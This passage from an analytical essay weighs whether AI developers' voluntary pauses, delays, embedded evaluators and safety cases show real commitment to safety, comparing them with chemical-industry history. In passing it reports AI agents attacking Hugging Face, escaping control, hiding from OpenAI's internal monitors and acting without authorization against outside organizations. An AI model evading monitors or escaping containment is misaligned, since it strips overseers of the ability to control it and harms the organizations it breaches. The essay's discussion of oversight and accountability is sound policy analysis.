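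Anthropic had raised $81 billion in a share sale completed by 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A six-week delay does not easily explain so large a rise, so something else may have caused it. The timing counts against the theory that Anthropic announced the delay to attract buyers for the share sale, because it had already sold the shares. Anthropic released two products, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, just before the sale, on 9 November (CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up*).

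Outsiders also cannot check whether the run would have been ready in November. Large technical projects are often late, and a company could present an ordinary delay as restraint. Moving senior researchers to other work is harder to explain as part of an ordinary delay, since a company that was behind schedule would want them on the late project.

The delay slows Anthropic's development but does not bring it back to its former pace. METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data and interview its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all progress stopped for six weeks, the remaining 46 weeks of a year at that speed would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old one.

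Amodei announced a smaller restraint at the same time. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving later models. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that he wants a law imposing a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every developer. Anthropic's voluntary wait is therefore about a sixth to a quarter of what he considers necessary. That is understandable if a longer wait would only put it behind less careful companies, but it also indicates roughly how much delay the company will accept on its own.

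In February Anthropic stopped promising to pause in cases where it lacked a significant lead. In November it postponed its next models even though it said competitors were close behind. The company was more willing to slow down, at least for a while, than its new policy required. Both the new policy and the old one were therefore poor guides to its conduct.

| Action | What preceded it | What happened next |
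|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays Claude, until March 2023 | No known incident or rule | Released after ChatGPT; Anthropic later led the field in some areas |
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Dangerous abilities found in its own tests | Model of the same class on general sale by June, with safeguards |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | Attack on Hugging Face; possible Critical rating | Resumed after two weeks; another escape on 20 September |
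| Anthropic halts cyber evaluations and some training, August 2026 | Breaches of three organizations | Training pauses lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September 2026 | Second escape | Resumed after 11 days, without internet access |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results in its own tests | GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | No incident, by its own account | Due to start in January at the earliest |

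### How far the comparison with older industries holds

Like DuPont and 3M, AI developers know a great deal that outsiders don't. Outsiders could find out about the attack on Hugging Face because it had a victim, but they could not have discovered a flaw that let agents hide from OpenAI's internal monitors unless OpenAI let someone look. OpenAI's general review after July led it to inform more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. As with 3M's 244 violations, a high number partly reflects a willingness to search, so developers that report fewer incidents have not necessarily had fewer.

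A single AI developer also faces several distinct hazards. Customers may misuse its models for hacking or biological weapons, the models may act against instructions, and someone may steal them. Precautions against one hazard do not necessarily reduce the others. Restricting Mythos to vetted customers makes misuse harder but does nothing to contain the model while Anthropic is testing it. Anthropic's security tests were already breaching other organizations' systems in the months when it was receiving credit for withholding Mythos. This resembles, on a smaller scale, DuPont's sampling of Lubeck's tap water weeks after its announcement on CFCs, but Anthropic reported its breaches within about three months, while DuPont withheld its evidence for years.

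The comparison is weaker on management, because OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman and Anthropic's Amodei are founders who still run their companies. If a company has a 10 percent chance each year of getting new managers, an observer who is 63 percent confident that it is careful would still be about 60 percent confident a year later. Past actions should therefore be better evidence about these companies than the Tylenol recall was about Johnson & Johnson in 2009. But founders can also change their minds, as DuPont's long-serving managers did about CFCs and as Anthropic's founders did when the company changed its policy in February.

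Observers learned within 33 days that OpenAI's first round of repairs was inadequate, whereas residents of Little Hocking waited almost 18 years to hear about PFOA. But the AI companies have a short history. Seven months of conduct after the Mythos announcement is weak evidence of what Anthropic will do over ten years, and a good record over such a short period could mean that the hardest choices have not come yet.

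Improvement is also much harder to measure for AI developers. Monsanto could count pounds of air emissions and car regulators can count injuries, but AI developers have no agreed unit of harm. OpenAI has proposed that developers compare their progress partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text rather than how dangerous it is. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. A developer could therefore claim to have kept a promise to become safer by choosing whichever measure improved.

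Governments are still deciding what AI developers must do, so developers' motives are harder to identify than they would be under settled rules. On the day Amodei proposed his law, Altman and Brockman called for common standards so that companies that put safety first would not lose out to others. They cited the September pause as safety work that had hurt OpenAI's competitive position (People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*). Anthropic and OpenAI might both be trying to shape the rules, and critics have asked whether stricter rules would favour established developers.

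One way to judge this is to ask whom each rule would hurt, as with DuPont's support for limits on CFCs. Anthropic has already begun working with evaluators embedded in the company, so a rule requiring them would burden some of its competitors more. A mandatory wait before using a new model to improve the next would take a large advantage from Anthropic, which says it has reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. It would also slow a major competitor, since Google DeepMind has credited self-improvement for progress in its Gemini models. Amodei's support for the wait is therefore better evidence of concern than his support for embedded evaluators, but not proof that the rule would leave Anthropic worse off.

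### Which actions would be informative

The laboratories can make a reasonable case that their record deserves some trust. No American law made them stop training or withhold a model that customers wanted, and they acted within weeks of learning about problems rather than decades. Amodei (2026) also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that costly good practice spreads. He says he asked recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then became much more interested in the practice. If he is right, the restraint can be worth its cost to Anthropic and still benefit the public, because competitors have to match it.

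Sceptics have an equally serious case. Most of the pauses followed embarrassing incidents, lasted days or weeks, and had little effect on sales. Both companies decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. Companies also seem to have been more likely to weaken their more binding promises. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, and OpenAI's plan for outside evaluators falls short of what Altman first promised. If good practice spreads because it attracts recruits, companies also have a reason to favour practices that recruits have heard of.

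Careless companies should have more to lose than careful ones from opening themselves to inspection. On 12 September Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with access like that of employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four respected organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but concluded that the access does not meet Altman's promise. Apollo, for instance, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may say how the removals affect its conclusions.

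These terms are much stronger than the signed self-assessments that Responsible Care began with, but weaker than oversight by the nuclear industry's institute, whose reports could lead a regulator to shut a plant. The evaluators can embarrass OpenAI but cannot stop it. Even so, the agreements are probably better evidence of good faith than the 11-day pause, because a company with a serious problem to hide would risk more by letting in six investigators than by pausing.

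Factories that reported their own violations went on to improve, and few of the famous voluntary safety actions have comparable evidence of better conduct afterward. Outsiders should therefore give most weight to a developer's disclosure of a dangerous flaw that is expensive to fix and that nobody else would have found. The disclosures of summer 2026 only partly fit this description, because the attack on Hugging Face had already prompted people to investigate.

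Delays and withheld products are informative when they come before any incident, when competitors are ready to take the customers, and when the company could have sold the product profitably. Anthropic's delay until January came when competitors were ready to take its customers and, if we accept the company's account, before any incident. The delay would be more convincing if Anthropic had published the standard its safeguards must meet before training starts. Without that standard, the company can start training in January and say it is satisfied with its safeguards, and outsiders will have no way to check.

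On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Companies in aviation and nuclear power use such documents, called safety cases, to argue from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI treats safety cases as rigorous as those industries' as an aspiration. Its 18 November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, kept the requirement, and the company conceded that it would slow releases, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* by the Chinese news site IT之家. If OpenAI lets outsiders read its safety cases and delays a profitable model because one is inadequate, that would be considerably stronger evidence than its pauses so far.
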